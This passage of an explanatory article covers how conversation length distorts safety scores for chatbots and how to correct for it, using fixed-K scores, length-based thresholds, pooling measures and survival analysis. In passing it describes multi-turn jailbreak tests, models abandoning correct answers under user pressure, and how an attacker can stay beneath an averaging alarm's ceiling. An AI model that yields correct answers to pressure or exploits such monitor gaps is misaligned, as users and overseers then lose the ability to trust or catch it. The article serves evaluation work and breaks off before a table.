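An unbiased estimate can still be noisy, so *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares estimators of this kind by their average squared error as well as their bias. When a conversation has exactly K turns (K = N), the only possible draw is the whole conversation, and the formula returns the observed maximum. Scores are steadier for conversations much longer than K, because the formula averages over many draws.

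### What the adjustment changed in the ChatGPT trial

Phang and colleagues kept unadjusted scores in their main results but also tried the fixed-K score on data from their 28-day trial. They divided participants into ten groups by time spent using ChatGPT and averaged each participant's adjusted scores. The pattern across the groups stayed similar, but the heaviest users scored relatively lower than they had without the adjustment, which the researchers attribute to those users' longer conversations.

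This suggests that length explains some but not all of the heavy users' higher scores. The researchers don't give the value of K, so it is hard to say how much length explains. They only assume that a standard conversation has at least K messages. If K were larger than most conversations, the adjustment would leave most scores unchanged, so similar patterns would not be surprising.

The researchers present the adjustment as a remedy for false positives, but the formula treats a genuine request for comfort the same way as a classifier's mistake. Heavy users' lower scores therefore don't show that their extra activations were false.

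### Short conversations, order and the choice of K

The correction does not change the scores of conversations shorter than K. The table shows the expected scores when each turn has an independent 2% chance of being flagged.

| Turns | Any-violation rule | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
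| 20 | 33.2% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 33.2% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 33.2% |

A small K removes length bias from more conversations but also moves the score closer to a per-turn rate. At K = 1, the score is the share of flagged turns.

The choice of K can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models are tested on 20-turn conversations. The first has exactly one flag in every conversation, while the second has 15 flags in one conversation out of ten and none in the rest. The first model looks better at K = 1, where it scores 5% against the second's 7.5%, but worse at K = 10, where it scores 50% against 10%. Evaluators should therefore choose K before they see the results and report it, preferably with results for a few other values.

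The score also ignores the order of turns. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the pass@k formula assumes independent attempts, and says that applying the formula to the test cases of a single program is a category error. Turns in a conversation aren't independent attempts either. The fixed-K score is still correct for K turns drawn at random, but it may not equal the chance of a flag in a real conversation of K turns.

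If one violation makes the next more likely, some length bias remains. In the two-state chain with a per-turn rate of 5% and a repeat probability of 68%, the expected score at K = 10 is 18% for 10-turn conversations but approaches 40% for very long ones. The score rises because the ten drawn turns lie further apart in a longer conversation, so they behave more like independent turns. The expected score is the same at every length of at least K if conversations differ only in their constant per-turn rates and those rates are unrelated to length.

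An evaluator can take the order of turns into account by calculating the share of all stretches of K consecutive turns that contain at least one flag. A 40-turn conversation has 31 stretches of ten turns. If turns 20 and 21 are flagged, the share is 35% (11 of 31). If turns 10 and 30 are flagged, it is 65% (20 of 31). The fixed-K score is 44% in both cases. In the chain, the score based on consecutive turns has an expected value of 18% at every length of at least ten turns.

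Stopping a conversation at its first violation also breaks the correction, because N then depends on the flags. With a 10% hazard on every turn and a limit of eight turns, the expected fixed-3 score is 43.5%, although the true chance of a violation within three turns is 27.1%. A conversation with its first violation on turn 2 scores 100%, and one with its first violation on turn 8 still scores 37.5%, even though its first three turns had none.

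### Scoring only the first K turns

A simpler method is to apply the any-violation rule to the first K turns and ignore the rest. In the example with early stopping, this gives the correct 27.1%. It doesn't require turns to be independent, and it directly measures how often a violation occurs within K turns.

Scoring only the first K turns discards data. With a 2% per-turn violation rate, 40-turn conversations and K set to 10, three-quarters of the turns go unused, so the score needs about four times as many conversations to be as precise as an estimate that uses every turn. If some conversations end before turn K without a flag, counting them as clean makes the rate too low, and dropping them may leave an unrepresentative sample.

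The first K turns can also differ from the rest. In *SAGE*, the simulated user starts with harmless messages and presses for harmful replies later, so a short cut-off would miss many of them. By contrast, after Ozmen and Majumdar equalised the length of their adversarial conversations, most of the remaining difference between successful and failed attacks lay in the early turns. That result concerns how a conversation develops and doesn't show when violations occur, so it only weakly supports an early cut-off.

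Evaluators can instead compare pairs of conversations with equal numbers of turns. Both conversations then have the same number of chances to get a high worst-turn score, and no turns need to be cut. Conversations without a match are left out of the comparison.

Mishra and colleagues tested detectors on 750 multi-turn attacks written by people and 222 harmless chats, matched for length at three user turns each. Their own trained system reached an AUROC of 0.919. Of two published safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 reached 0.695 and Qwen3Guard reached 0.997. Both had scored close to 1 on the researchers' synthetic conversations, but they differed on the new data, and turn count can't explain that difference.

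Conversations of equal length can still differ in ways that affect their scores. In the eight-turn benchmark by Mishra and colleagues, some harmful conversations involve collecting personal details about fictional people, while the harmless counterparts ask about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. Name-detection software can find more names in the harmless conversations, so one of the researchers' risk signals, which tracks disclosed information, can rank them as riskier.

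### Thresholds that rise with length

Another approach keeps every turn but demands a higher score in longer conversations. Suppose an evaluator wants to flag no more than 5% of clean conversations. If false flags are independent and each turn has a chance q of one, a clean conversation of N turns passes with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this to 95% gives

q = 1 − 0.95^(1/N).

For 20 turns, q is about 0.26%. If the scores of clean turns follow a normal distribution, the cutoff has to rise from 1.64 standard deviations above the mean for one turn to 2.80 for 20 turns.

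The stricter cutoff also misses more violations. The fourth column of the table is for a conversation with one violation, whose score is assumed to come from the same bell curve shifted up by three standard deviations.

| Turns | False flags allowed per turn | Cutoff | Chance of catching the violation | Clean conversations flagged if the cutoff stays at 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 91% | 5% |
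| 5 | 1.0% | 2.32 | 75% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 2.80 | 58% | 64% |
| 50 | 0.10% | 3.08 | 47% | 92% |
| 200 | 0.026% | 3.47 | 32% | over 99.9% |

In a 200-turn conversation, the evaluator would miss an isolated violation about two-thirds of the time. A model that commits many violations in a long conversation is easier to catch, because each violation gives the evaluator another chance.

Monitors that check a model repeatedly also lose sensitivity when they adjust for the number of checks. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) considers a monitor that tests for a fall in accuracy at every turn from turn 34 to turn 100, which is 67 checks. Splitting a 5% false-alarm allowance equally among them leaves about 0.075% for each, so the monitor can detect only larger falls.

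The formula for q assumes that false flags are independent. If they cluster in a few conversations, the judge flags fewer than 5% of clean conversations, and the cutoff is stricter than necessary. An evaluator can avoid the assumption by measuring the cutoff directly at each length.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, set a separate threshold at each text length for detectors of AI-written text. These detectors average a score over tokens (words or pieces of words). An average varies more in a short text, so false positives can become more common as texts get shorter, the reverse of what happens with a maximum. For a detector called Binoculars, a threshold intended to give 5% false positives on 200-token texts gave 29.4% on 10-token texts. With separate thresholds, the average false positive rate stayed between 4.93% and 5.02% for all three detectors and all six lengths.

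The length groups have to be narrow. With one threshold for all texts from 10 to 100 tokens, the detector Binoculars had a false-positive rate of 10.6% at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100. Rates also differed between kinds of text of the same length. At 50 tokens, a single threshold for another detector gave a false-positive rate of 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news. Similarly, a threshold set on a mixture of chats could be too strict for recipes and too lenient for medical advice.

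Janga and Zhan add a rule for lengths at which a detector catches too little. If even an optimistic estimate of its detection rate falls below a chosen minimum, the system reports that there isn't enough evidence to decide. With a minimum of 80%, the system gave no verdict at any length tested. The same rule could apply to conversations, but it would probably withhold verdicts on the longest conversations.

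### From a maximum to a tail probability

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how far a score exceeds the threshold. A report can instead give how often an ordinary conversation of the same length would have a worst-turn score at least as high.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses the distribution F(x)ᴺ to show why the best of several noisy estimates of a model's skill tends to be too high. The same distribution gives the tail probability of a worst-turn score. On a scale of whole numbers, a conversation of N independent turns reaches a maximum of M or more with probability

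1 − F(M − 1)ᴺ.

The standard of comparison here is invented model A, whose turns score 7 or higher 4% of the time. Its worst turn scores 7 or higher in 18% of five-turn conversations, 56% of twenty-turn conversations and 98% of hundred-turn conversations. So a worst score of 7 is fairly unusual in a short conversation but ordinary in a long one.

A scale that ends at 10 limits this method. Model A scores 10 on 0.4% of turns, so 7.7% of its twenty-turn conversations have a maximum of 10. That is the lowest tail probability a twenty-turn conversation can get, so an evaluator who flags only tail probabilities of 5% or less will never flag one, however bad it is. The same is true of any Model A conversation with 13 or more turns.

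Janga and Zhan's method gives a tail probability without assuming that turns are independent. Applied to conversations, it has three steps:

1. Collect m clean conversations of about the same length as the one in question.
2. Find the maximum score of each.
3. Count how many of these maximums are at least as high as the new one, add 1, and divide by m + 1.

If 6 of 199 clean conversations of the same length have a maximum score at least as high as the new conversation's, the tail probability is (6 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 3.5%. If the new conversation is clean and comes from the same population, the chance of a tail probability of 5% or less is at most 5%, even if high scores cluster within conversations. With m clean conversations, the smallest possible tail probability is 1/(m + 1), so the evaluator needs at least 19 clean conversations at each length to reach 5%.

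Evaluators should compare every model with the same reference conversations. If they compare each model only with its own past conversations, they will find about the same share of unusual conversations for every model, and a model that always behaves badly will look normal.

*The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) uses a simpler discount. It labels each message by its strongest sentence, which makes long messages more likely to get a label. To compensate, it applies a multiplier that equals 1 for a message of average length, rises towards 2 for very short messages and falls towards 0 for very long ones. The multiplier isn't based on the distribution of scores, so it may correct too much or too little. In a safety evaluation, it could also reduce the score for a grave violation in a very long conversation almost to zero.

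### Between the maximum and the mean

Machine learning systems that judge a group of items by the items' individual scores face a choice between the maximum and the mean. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) explains that a few positive items among many negative ones can have little effect on the mean, while a single negative item with a high score can make the maximum too high.

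Several measures fall in between. A top-k mean averages the k highest scores. A power mean raises every score to a power r, averages the results and takes the r-th root:

power mean = [(s₁ʳ + … + s_Nʳ)/N]^(1/r).

A power mean with exponent r equals the ordinary mean when r is 1 and approaches the maximum as r grows. A soft-max weighted average gives each score s a weight proportional to eˢ, so higher scores count for more. With a rolling mean, the evaluator averages the scores of neighbouring turns and takes the highest average.

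The next table applies each measure to the six scores from the conversation about a cold (1, 0, 2, 7, 1 and 3). The last column shows the results after adding 14 more turns, each with a score of 1.

| Measure | 6 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Expected maximum of 3 random turns | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Power mean with r = 4 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Mean of the 3 highest scores | 4.0 | 4.0 |
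| Highest 3-turn rolling mean | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Soft-max weighted average, scores divided by 10 first | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Mean | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The top-3 mean and the highest rolling mean don't fall when quiet turns follow the dangerous advice, but they still tend to rise with length when the extra turns have the same score distribution as the earlier ones. For normally distributed scores, going from five turns to twenty raises the expected maximum by 0.70 standard deviations and the expected top-3 mean by 0.92. The top-3 mean rises more because the three highest of five scores include the median, while the three highest of twenty all tend to be high.

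A top-k mean can still depend on length, because a longer document has more chances to contain high scores. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which scores how training documents relate to a model's behaviour, says that a top-k mean does not depend on length when k is smaller than the shortest document, but this is true only of the divisor, which is always k.

Averaging a fixed share of the worst turns works better than averaging a fixed number of them. For normally distributed scores, the mean of the worst fifth is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the overall mean in five-turn conversations and 1.33 in twenty-turn conversations, and it levels off at 1.40. A power mean also levels off. With r = 4, model A's power mean averages 2.4 over one turn and approaches 4.1 in long conversations, while its maximum approaches 10.

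A soft-max weighted average can lose its emphasis on high scores. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) shows that when scores lie between 0 and 1, this average becomes more like an ordinary mean as the number of items grows. A score of 1 gets only about 2.7 times the weight of a score of 0, so one turn scoring 1 among 99 scoring 0 gets less than 3% of the total weight.

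Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several such compromises on long inputs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These classifiers score tokens instead of turns. One takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens, and another adds up several maximums. Classifiers based on maximums handled long inputs better than those that averaged the whole input, since harmful content may fill only a small part of a long prompt. The benefit of detecting a weak signal can therefore outweigh the extra false flags from a maximum.

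A formula that combines the highest message score with the share of suspicious messages can also penalise short conversations. *Peak + Accumulation* adds 0.45 times that share to the highest score and blocks a request at 0.7. If only one of four messages is suspicious and it scores 0.3, the total is 0.41 and the request passes. If that message is the only one in the conversation, the share is 100%, the total is 0.75 and the formula blocks the request.

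## Rates per turn and time to the first violation

An evaluator who has turn-level flags can replace the worst-turn score with the number of flags per turn or the number of turns that usually pass before the first flag. Both measures allow comparisons between long and short conversations, but a per-turn rate can obscure a single serious violation, and the time to the first flag leaves out everything after it.

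### Two versions of the per-turn rate

Suppose conversation i has nᵢ turns and the judge flagged mᵢ of them. For k conversations, the per-turn rate has two versions:

pooled rate = (m₁ + … + m_k) / (n₁ + … + n_k)

averaged rate = (m₁/n₁ + … + m_k/n_k) / k.

The pooled rate is the share of all turns in the data that are flagged. The averaged rate is the share of flagged turns in each conversation, averaged across conversations with equal weight. The two rates can differ widely if long conversations have a different share of flagged turns from short ones.

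| | Conversations | Turns | Flagged turns | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 turns each | 90 | 450 | 9 | 2% |
| 100 turns each | 10 | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| All | 100 | 1,450 | 129 | 8.9% pooled, 3.0% averaged |

The ten long conversations contain 69% of the turns, so they dominate the pooled rate, but they count for 10% of the averaged rate. If all ten came from one heavy user, the pooled rate would mostly reflect that user's conversations. Schessl's chatbot data has this problem because most of it came from one of four users.

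The pooled rate is better for questions about the total amount of bad output, and the averaged rate for questions about the typical conversation. The averaged rate is usually noisier, because a single flag in a one-turn conversation gives that conversation a rate of 100%. It is also far too high when conversations stop at the first violation. A large gap between the two rates means that the share of flagged turns varies with conversation length.

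### One grave turn among many good ones

The main objection to averaging is that it can hide a serious failure. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 10 (worst), a conversation with nineteen 1s and one 10 averages 1.45. A conversation with twenty 2s averages 2.0, so it looks worse, although none of its replies was dangerous.

*Peak + Accumulation* raises a different problem, which it calls a ceiling. A weighted average of turn scores can't exceed the highest one, so if every user message scores 0.5 and the alarm goes off at 0.7, an attacker can continue forever without setting it off. In a test on nine handwritten attacks, five had averages between 0.3 and 0.5, even though every user message in them matched a suspicious pattern.

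The average of a hundred turns that each score 0.5 is 0.5, the same as for one such turn. This is a defect in an alarm that should respond to persistence, but it is no reason to prefer the worst turn to the average, because the maximum of those hundred scores is also 0.5. An evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves per turn needs a score that stays the same as identical turns accumulate.

An average score can hide a bad turn more easily when the conversation is longer or the cut-off is lower. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained image-reading models to stay safe in dialogues of one to ten turns. A judge scored the safety of each reply from −3 to 3, and a dialogue needed an average of at least 2.8 to pass on safety. A dialogue with one score of 1 and nine 3s averages exactly 2.8 and passes, but one with a single 1 and four 3s averages 2.6 and fails. A harmful reply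 scores −1 or lower, so a dialogue containing one would need at least nineteen 3s to pass, which is impossible within ten turns. In training, the researchers added the lowest turn score to the average so that a bad turn would not be "washed out".

Some evidence suggests that averaging turn scores loses little information in short conversations. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations with simulated users who had psychiatric vulnerabilities. The rank correlation between the average turn score and the rating of the whole transcript was 0.87.

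These conversations had at most ten turns, so the score of a single grave reply had at least a tenth of the weight in the average. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how well an average works when one reply in a hundred is dangerous. The safest chatbot had a mean rating of about 1 out of 10 and the next safest about 3, and with differences that large, almost any sensible summary of the turn scores would correlate highly with the ratings. The comparison covers only the average, so it can't show whether the highest turn score would have correlated just as well.

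### Counting turns until the first flag

Survival analysis is a set of methods for studying how long it takes until something happens when some cases drop out of view first. Medical researchers use it for deaths and relapses. For conversations, the event is usually the first flag, and the calculation has four steps:

1. For each turn t, count the conversations at risk, meaning those that reached turn t with no earlier flag. Call this number rₜ.
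2. Count the conversations with their first flag at turn t. Call this number dₜ.
3. Estimate the hazard at turn t as dₜ/rₜ.
4. Multiply the chances of escaping, 1 − dₜ/rₜ, from the first turn up to turn t. The product, S(t), estimates the share of conversations that would still be free of flags after t turns.

A plot of S(t) against t is called a Kaplan–Meier curve. A censored conversation, which ends before any flag, counts as at risk for each turn it had, then drops out of the calculation. The evaluator neither discards it nor treats it as proof that it would never have been flagged.

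In an example with five conversations and a limit of six turns, the judge first flags conversation A at turn 2, C at turn 4 and E at turn 6. Conversation B ends without a flag when the user leaves after turn 3, and conversation D reaches the limit without one.

| Turn | At risk | First flags | Hazard | Still unflagged, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 (A) | 20% | 80% |
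| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 80% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 (C) | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 (E) | 50% | 27% |

The conversation rate is three in five, or 60%, while the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the chance of a flag within six turns is 73%. The difference comes from conversation B. After turn 3, the hazards of the remaining conversations imply a two-thirds chance of a flag by turn 6. The method in effect gives B that chance, which brings the total to 3⅔ flagged conversations out of five.

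This estimate is right only if conversations that end early would have had the same hazard as those that continued. It is probably too low if users leave because the replies have become worrying, and it is too high if the people who leave early mostly had harmless requests. The evaluator can set limits on the true share without this assumption. For these five conversations, it is 60% if B would have had no violation and 80% if B would have had one.

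The curve also gives an average time. The restricted mean survival time is the area under the curve up to a chosen turn K, which is the average number of turns up to and including the first flag, with any longer wait counted as K. In the example it is

1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.53 + 0.53 ≈ 4.7 turns out of 6.

An ordinary mean would require knowing when conversation D would eventually have had a flag.

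Weilnhammer and colleagues calculated something close to a restricted mean when they measured how many turns passed before a chatbot's score reached 5. They entered 10 for conversations that never reached 5. That is correct for a conversation that lasted ten turns, but for one that ended after six, it assumes that the next four turns would also have stayed below 5. The researchers later continued 766 conversations that had stopped early, and the average transcript rating rose by only 0.23 points, so the assumption probably caused little error. The error could be much larger when conversations end long before the limit.

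Censoring is hardest to handle when failures are very rare. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) applies survival analysis to the number of replies a model gives to one prompt before an unsafe one appears. The paper gives the example of a one-in-a-million chance that a reply is unsafe. At that rate, sampling ten replies per prompt would leave nearly every prompt censored, and the survival curve would stay at 100%.

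### How the hazard differs from the per-turn rate

A per-turn rate includes repeated violations, while the hazard counts only first ones, so the two can differ widely. Of the medical conversations in *TAF-MED*, 2,915 began with a safe reply, and 1,565 of these had their first unsafe reply at turn 2, a hazard of 53.7%. Of the remaining 1,350, 224 had theirs at turn 3, a hazard of 16.6%. But 53.1% of all third replies were unsafe, so most of the unsafe third replies came from conversations in which the model had already given an unsafe answer.

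Among conversations that had stayed safe for two turns, about one in six became unsafe on the third. This hazard is much lower than the overall third-turn rate of about one half, but it doesn't measure recovery. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 had a safe third reply. A survival curve can't show these recoveries either, because those conversations had already left the risk set.

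### What the timing of failures shows

Two models can fail equally often but at different times. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an AI agent could keep waiting for a larger reward or take a small one, which ended the run and counted as a failure. The study included 84,540 trials with eight models.

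About 17% of runs failed, and 6.2% failed at the first step. If the hazard had stayed at 6.2%, about 72% would have failed by step 20, so it must have averaged less than 1% after the first step. GPT-OSS-20B and Devstral had similar totals, with 1,363 and 1,183 failures that the researchers could classify by the agent's stated reason. GPT-OSS-20B's failures were concentrated in the first steps, while Devstral's hazard rose again near the end. Because of this difference in timing, which the totals don't show, a developer who needs an agent for five steps could reasonably choose a different model from one who needs it for twenty.

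The researchers sorted the curves into loose groups by shape, and they list Qwen3-235B both among the models with a nearly flat hazard and among those with an early spike. The combined hazard falls partly because it mixes conditions with different failure rates. Agents told to act as a child had 8.65 times the odds of failing at a given step as those told to act as an adult, so they tended to leave the risk set early. Censoring doesn't distort these estimates, since every run that didn't fail continued to step 20.

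The dialogues in *SaFeR-Steer* followed scripts of one to ten turns, with an average of 6.3, so some may have ended before a failure could occur. Hu and colleagues report the share of dialogues with any unsafe reply and the Kaplan–Meier estimate at turn 8, which appears in the table, converted to the chance of a failure by that turn.

| Model | Dialogues with any unsafe reply | Estimated failures by turn 8 |
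|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, before training | 82.1% | 94.0% |
| Smaller model, after training | 32.2% | 32.3% |
| Larger model, before training | 67.9% | 87.1% |
| Larger model, after training | 28.2% | 28.8% |

The larger model improves by about 40 percentage points on the simple share and by 58 on the survival estimate. Many scripts ended before turn 8, so the untrained model could not fail on the later turns, which could plausibly explain the gap. But the researchers don't state the cut-off for an "unsafe" reply in the first column, so the two columns may use different cut-offs. The trained models' dialogues were just as short, yet their two columns almost agree, which suggests that different cut-offs account for some of the gap.

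The survival analysis counted any score below 2 as a failure. The judge's instructions give a bare refusal a 0, so some failures were unhelpful refusals rather than harmful answers. When the researchers counted only negative scores as failures, an estimated 9% of the original model's dialogues and 80% of the trained model's survived ten turns, so the main result doesn't depend on this choice.

Censoring may be related to risk in these data. The scripts begin with harmless turns, and the harmful request comes later. If scripts tend to end soon after that request, a dialogue that ends without a failure has already passed its hardest turn. The Kaplan–Meier method would still assign it the hazard of dialogues whose harmful request was yet to come, and would overstate its risk.

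Survival analysis can also show which conversations are likely to fail soon. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, asked nine models factual questions and then challenged correct answers with up to eight follow-up messages, such as appeals to emotion or to expert opinion. The event was the first time a model abandoned its correct answer. Of the 140 conversations held back for testing, 88 failed, at round 5.7 on average. The other 52 reached round 8 without failing and were censored there.

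The failure rate of 63% doesn't distinguish a model that fails immediately from one that resists for seven rounds first. When Li and colleagues grouped conversations by predicted risk, the median time to failure was between 4.1 and 4.6 rounds in the high-risk group and about 8 in the low-risk group. They also built a monitor that estimates the chance of failure within the next two rounds. It warned of the failure in advance in 76% of the conversations that failed, and raised a false alarm in 19% of those that didn't. The conversations without a failure lasted longer, which gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, so length can't explain its success.

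One of their findings may itself reflect length. A sudden change of subject between two user messages raised the hazard, while the total change over a conversation appeared to lower it. The total can only grow from round to round, so conversations that last longer without a failure tend to have higher totals. If the statistical model used totals up to the first failure, longer survival would have produced the higher totals, rather than the reverse. A second model, which is less prone to this problem because it compares conversations at the same round, gave a result in the same direction.

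Censoring at a fixed round is harmless, but the study also selected conversations based on the models' answers, keeping only those with a correct first answer. A model that can answer only easy questions correctly would then defend only easy answers, and might look more steadfast than a more capable model that also had to defend difficult ones.

### The precedent in clinical trials

Drug researchers have the same problem with adverse events. They usually report the share of patients who had a particular event at least once, which is the any-violation rule applied to patients. Trials follow some patients for longer than others, so this share misses events that would have occurred after follow-up ended.

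Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, summarise a joint project in which drug companies and universities measured the resulting errors across 17 randomised trials and 186 types of adverse event. The simple share was off by less than 5% on average, but in the worst case it understated the risk by a factor of three. The Kaplan–Meier estimate overstated the risk by a factor of about 1.2 on average and up to five in the worst case.

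The errors didn't reliably cancel when the researchers compared two treatments. The ratio of simple shares was about right on average, but for some events it was too high by a factor of up to three. The ratio from Kaplan–Meier estimates was too low by a factor of up to four.

The Kaplan–Meier method went wrong because of competing events, which prevent the event of interest from ever happening. A patient who dies can't develop a rash later. Treating the death as censoring gives that patient the future risk of the survivors. The project recommends the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which adds up

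S(t − 1) × dₜ/rₜ

over all turns, where S(t − 1) is now the share of cases that have had neither event so far.

A refusal that ends a conversation can be a competing event. In an earlier example, a model committed a violation on 10% of turns and refused on another 20%, with a limit of eight turns. If refusals count as censoring, the chance of a violation within eight turns is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57.0%. If they count as competing events, it is 0.1 × (1 + 0.7 + … + 0.7⁷), or 31.4%. The first figure estimates the chance of a violation if users carried on after a refusal and the model's hazard stayed the same. The second is the share of conversations that contain a violation when refusals end them.

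A turn limit is ordinary censoring, since the evaluator imposed it. How to classify a user's decision to leave depends on what is being estimated. For the chance that a real conversation contains a violation, leaving is a competing event, because no violation can happen afterwards. For a model's risk over twenty turns, leaving is censoring, and the evaluator has to assume that the users who left were like those who stayed. In trials, Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2021) count a patient's withdrawal as a competing event if it may be related to the disease or the treatment.

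### Estimating the per-turn rate from conversation flags

Some data sets record only whether each conversation had a flag and how many turns it had. If turns are independent and have the same chance p of a flag, the evaluator can still estimate p. Write yᵢ = 1 for a flagged conversation and yᵢ = 0 for an unflagged one. The probability of the observed results is the product over all conversations of

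[1 − (1 − p)^nᵢ]^yᵢ × [(1 − p)^nᵢ]^(1 − yᵢ).

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of p that makes this product as large as possible.

Suppose the judge flagged 10 of 100 five-turn conversations and 34 of 100 twenty-turn conversations. The conversation rates are 10% and 34%, but the implied per-turn rates are almost equal:

1 − 0.90^(1/5) ≈ 2.1% and 1 − 0.66^(1/20) ≈ 2.1%.

The estimate from all 200 conversations is 2.1% per turn, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 2.7%. If the turns were independent, knowing the flag on each of the 2,500 turns would narrow the interval only slightly.

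A regression can do the same calculation and compare models at the same time. Let λ = −log(1 − p), which is almost equal to p when p is small. The chance R of a flag in n turns is then 1 − e^(−λn), the formula Stegherr and colleagues use to convert a rate of adverse events per unit of time into a probability. Rearranging gives

log(−log(1 − R)) = log λ + log n.

The left side is the complementary log-log transformation, which standard statistical software offers for yes-or-no outcomes. The evaluator enters log n as an offset, a term with its coefficient fixed at 1, and the intercept estimates log λ. If the evaluator adds a variable for which of the two models produced the conversation, with coefficient b, then e^b is the ratio of the models' values of λ, which is roughly the ratio of their per-turn rates.

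To check the assumptions, the evaluator can estimate the coefficient on log n instead of fixing it at 1. The estimate should be close to 1 if the hazard is constant and the same in every conversation. In the *SAGE* tests by Jindal and colleagues, the defect rates at limits of five and seven turns give a coefficient of 1.0. In the companion dialogues of Liao and colleagues, the rates at one and seven turns give 0.6, so a regression with the coefficient fixed at 1 would make the longer dialogues look too safe per turn. When the coefficient is well below 1, the evaluator can instead fit a beta distribution of per-turn rates to the same flags and lengths, if the data include several different lengths.

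The estimate becomes unreliable when almost every conversation has a flag. If the judge flags 98 of 100 conversations of 200 turns, the estimated per-turn rate is 1.9%. With 99 flagged, it is 2.3%. With all 100 flagged, the product keeps growing as p approaches 100%, so there is no useful estimate.

The formula also requires conversation lengths that don't depend on the flags. If conversations stop at the first violation, a flagged conversation of n turns has probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the pooled rate. In the earlier example with a 10% hazard and a limit of eight turns, the pooled rate is correct, while the regression with log n as an offset gives about 12%.

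## How unequal lengths distort comparisons between models

A model that misbehaves less often on each turn can still have the higher conversation rate if its conversations are longer. Suppose model A commits a violation on 2% of turns and has 8-turn conversations, while model B commits one on 1% of turns and has 30-turn conversations. If turns are independent and the judge makes no mistakes, the conversation rates are

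model A: 1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 14.9%

model B: 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26.0%.

Model B is half as likely to misbehave on any given turn, but a reader who sees only the per-conversation rates would choose model A.

### Where the ranking flips

The two conversation rates are equal when (1 − p_A)^(n_A) = (1 − p_B)^(n_B). Taking logarithms gives

n_B / n_A = log(1 − p_A) / log(1 − p_B).

With rates of 2% and 1%, this ratio is 2.01, so if model A's conversations have 8 turns, model B looks worse once its conversations reach 17. For small rates the ratio is close to p_A/p_B, so a model with a third of the violation rate per turn looks worse once its conversations are more than about three times as long. If violations clustered, with each having a 68% chance of being followed by another as in the earlier two-state chain, model B would look worse from 19 turns rather than 17.

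To see how much of the gap comes from length, we can calculate the conversation rate for every combination of the two rates and the two lengths.

| Per-turn rate | 8 turns | 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.9% (model A) | 45.5% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 26.0% (model B) |

Model B's rate is 11.1 percentage points higher. On the route from A to B through the top right cell, the extra turns add 30.5 points and the better behaviour then subtracts 19.4. On the route through the bottom left cell, the better behaviour subtracts 7.2 points and the extra turns then add 18.3. Both routes are correct, and they differ because extra turns add more points for a model with a higher per-turn rate. A common compromise is to average the two, which attributes +24.4 points to length and −13.3 to the per-turn rate.

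The order doesn't matter if the evaluator compares −log(1 − R), where R is the conversation rate. This quantity is 0.302 for model B and 0.162 for model A. B's value is 1.87 times A's, which is the product of a length ratio of 3.75 and a rate ratio of 0.50.

With real data, an evaluator can usually take only the route through the bottom left cell. They can cut off model B's conversations after 8 turns and count the flags, but model A's conversations have no turns 9 to 30 to examine.

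A larger sample doesn't remove the distortion from unequal lengths. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine a medical study that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Even if the difference is statistically significant, we can't conclude from it which treatment is better. They argue that researchers make this kind of mistake with attack success rates, the share of attempts to get harmful output from a model that succeed. One study may give each attack a single try and another may count the best of many, so the two measure different things under the same name.

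Length can also hide a real difference between models. If a model has a per-turn rate of 5% and its conversations last 60 turns, its conversation rate is 95.4%. If another has a per-turn rate of 2% and its conversations last 150 turns, its conversation rate is 95.2%. The two conversation rates are nearly equal, even though the first model misbehaves two and a half times as often per turn.

Long enough conversations distort the comparison even when both models' conversations are the same length. If one model commits a violation in 2% of turns and the other in 1%, the gap between the percentages of their conversations with a violation peaks at 25 points at 69 turns and shrinks to 2 points at 400.

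### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks

Security researchers often report that models fail more in multi-turn tests than in single-turn ones. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for the technology company Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all 15, in which the attacker could adapt each message to the model's replies.

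The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows how many independent attempts at the single-turn rate would produce the multi-turn rate.

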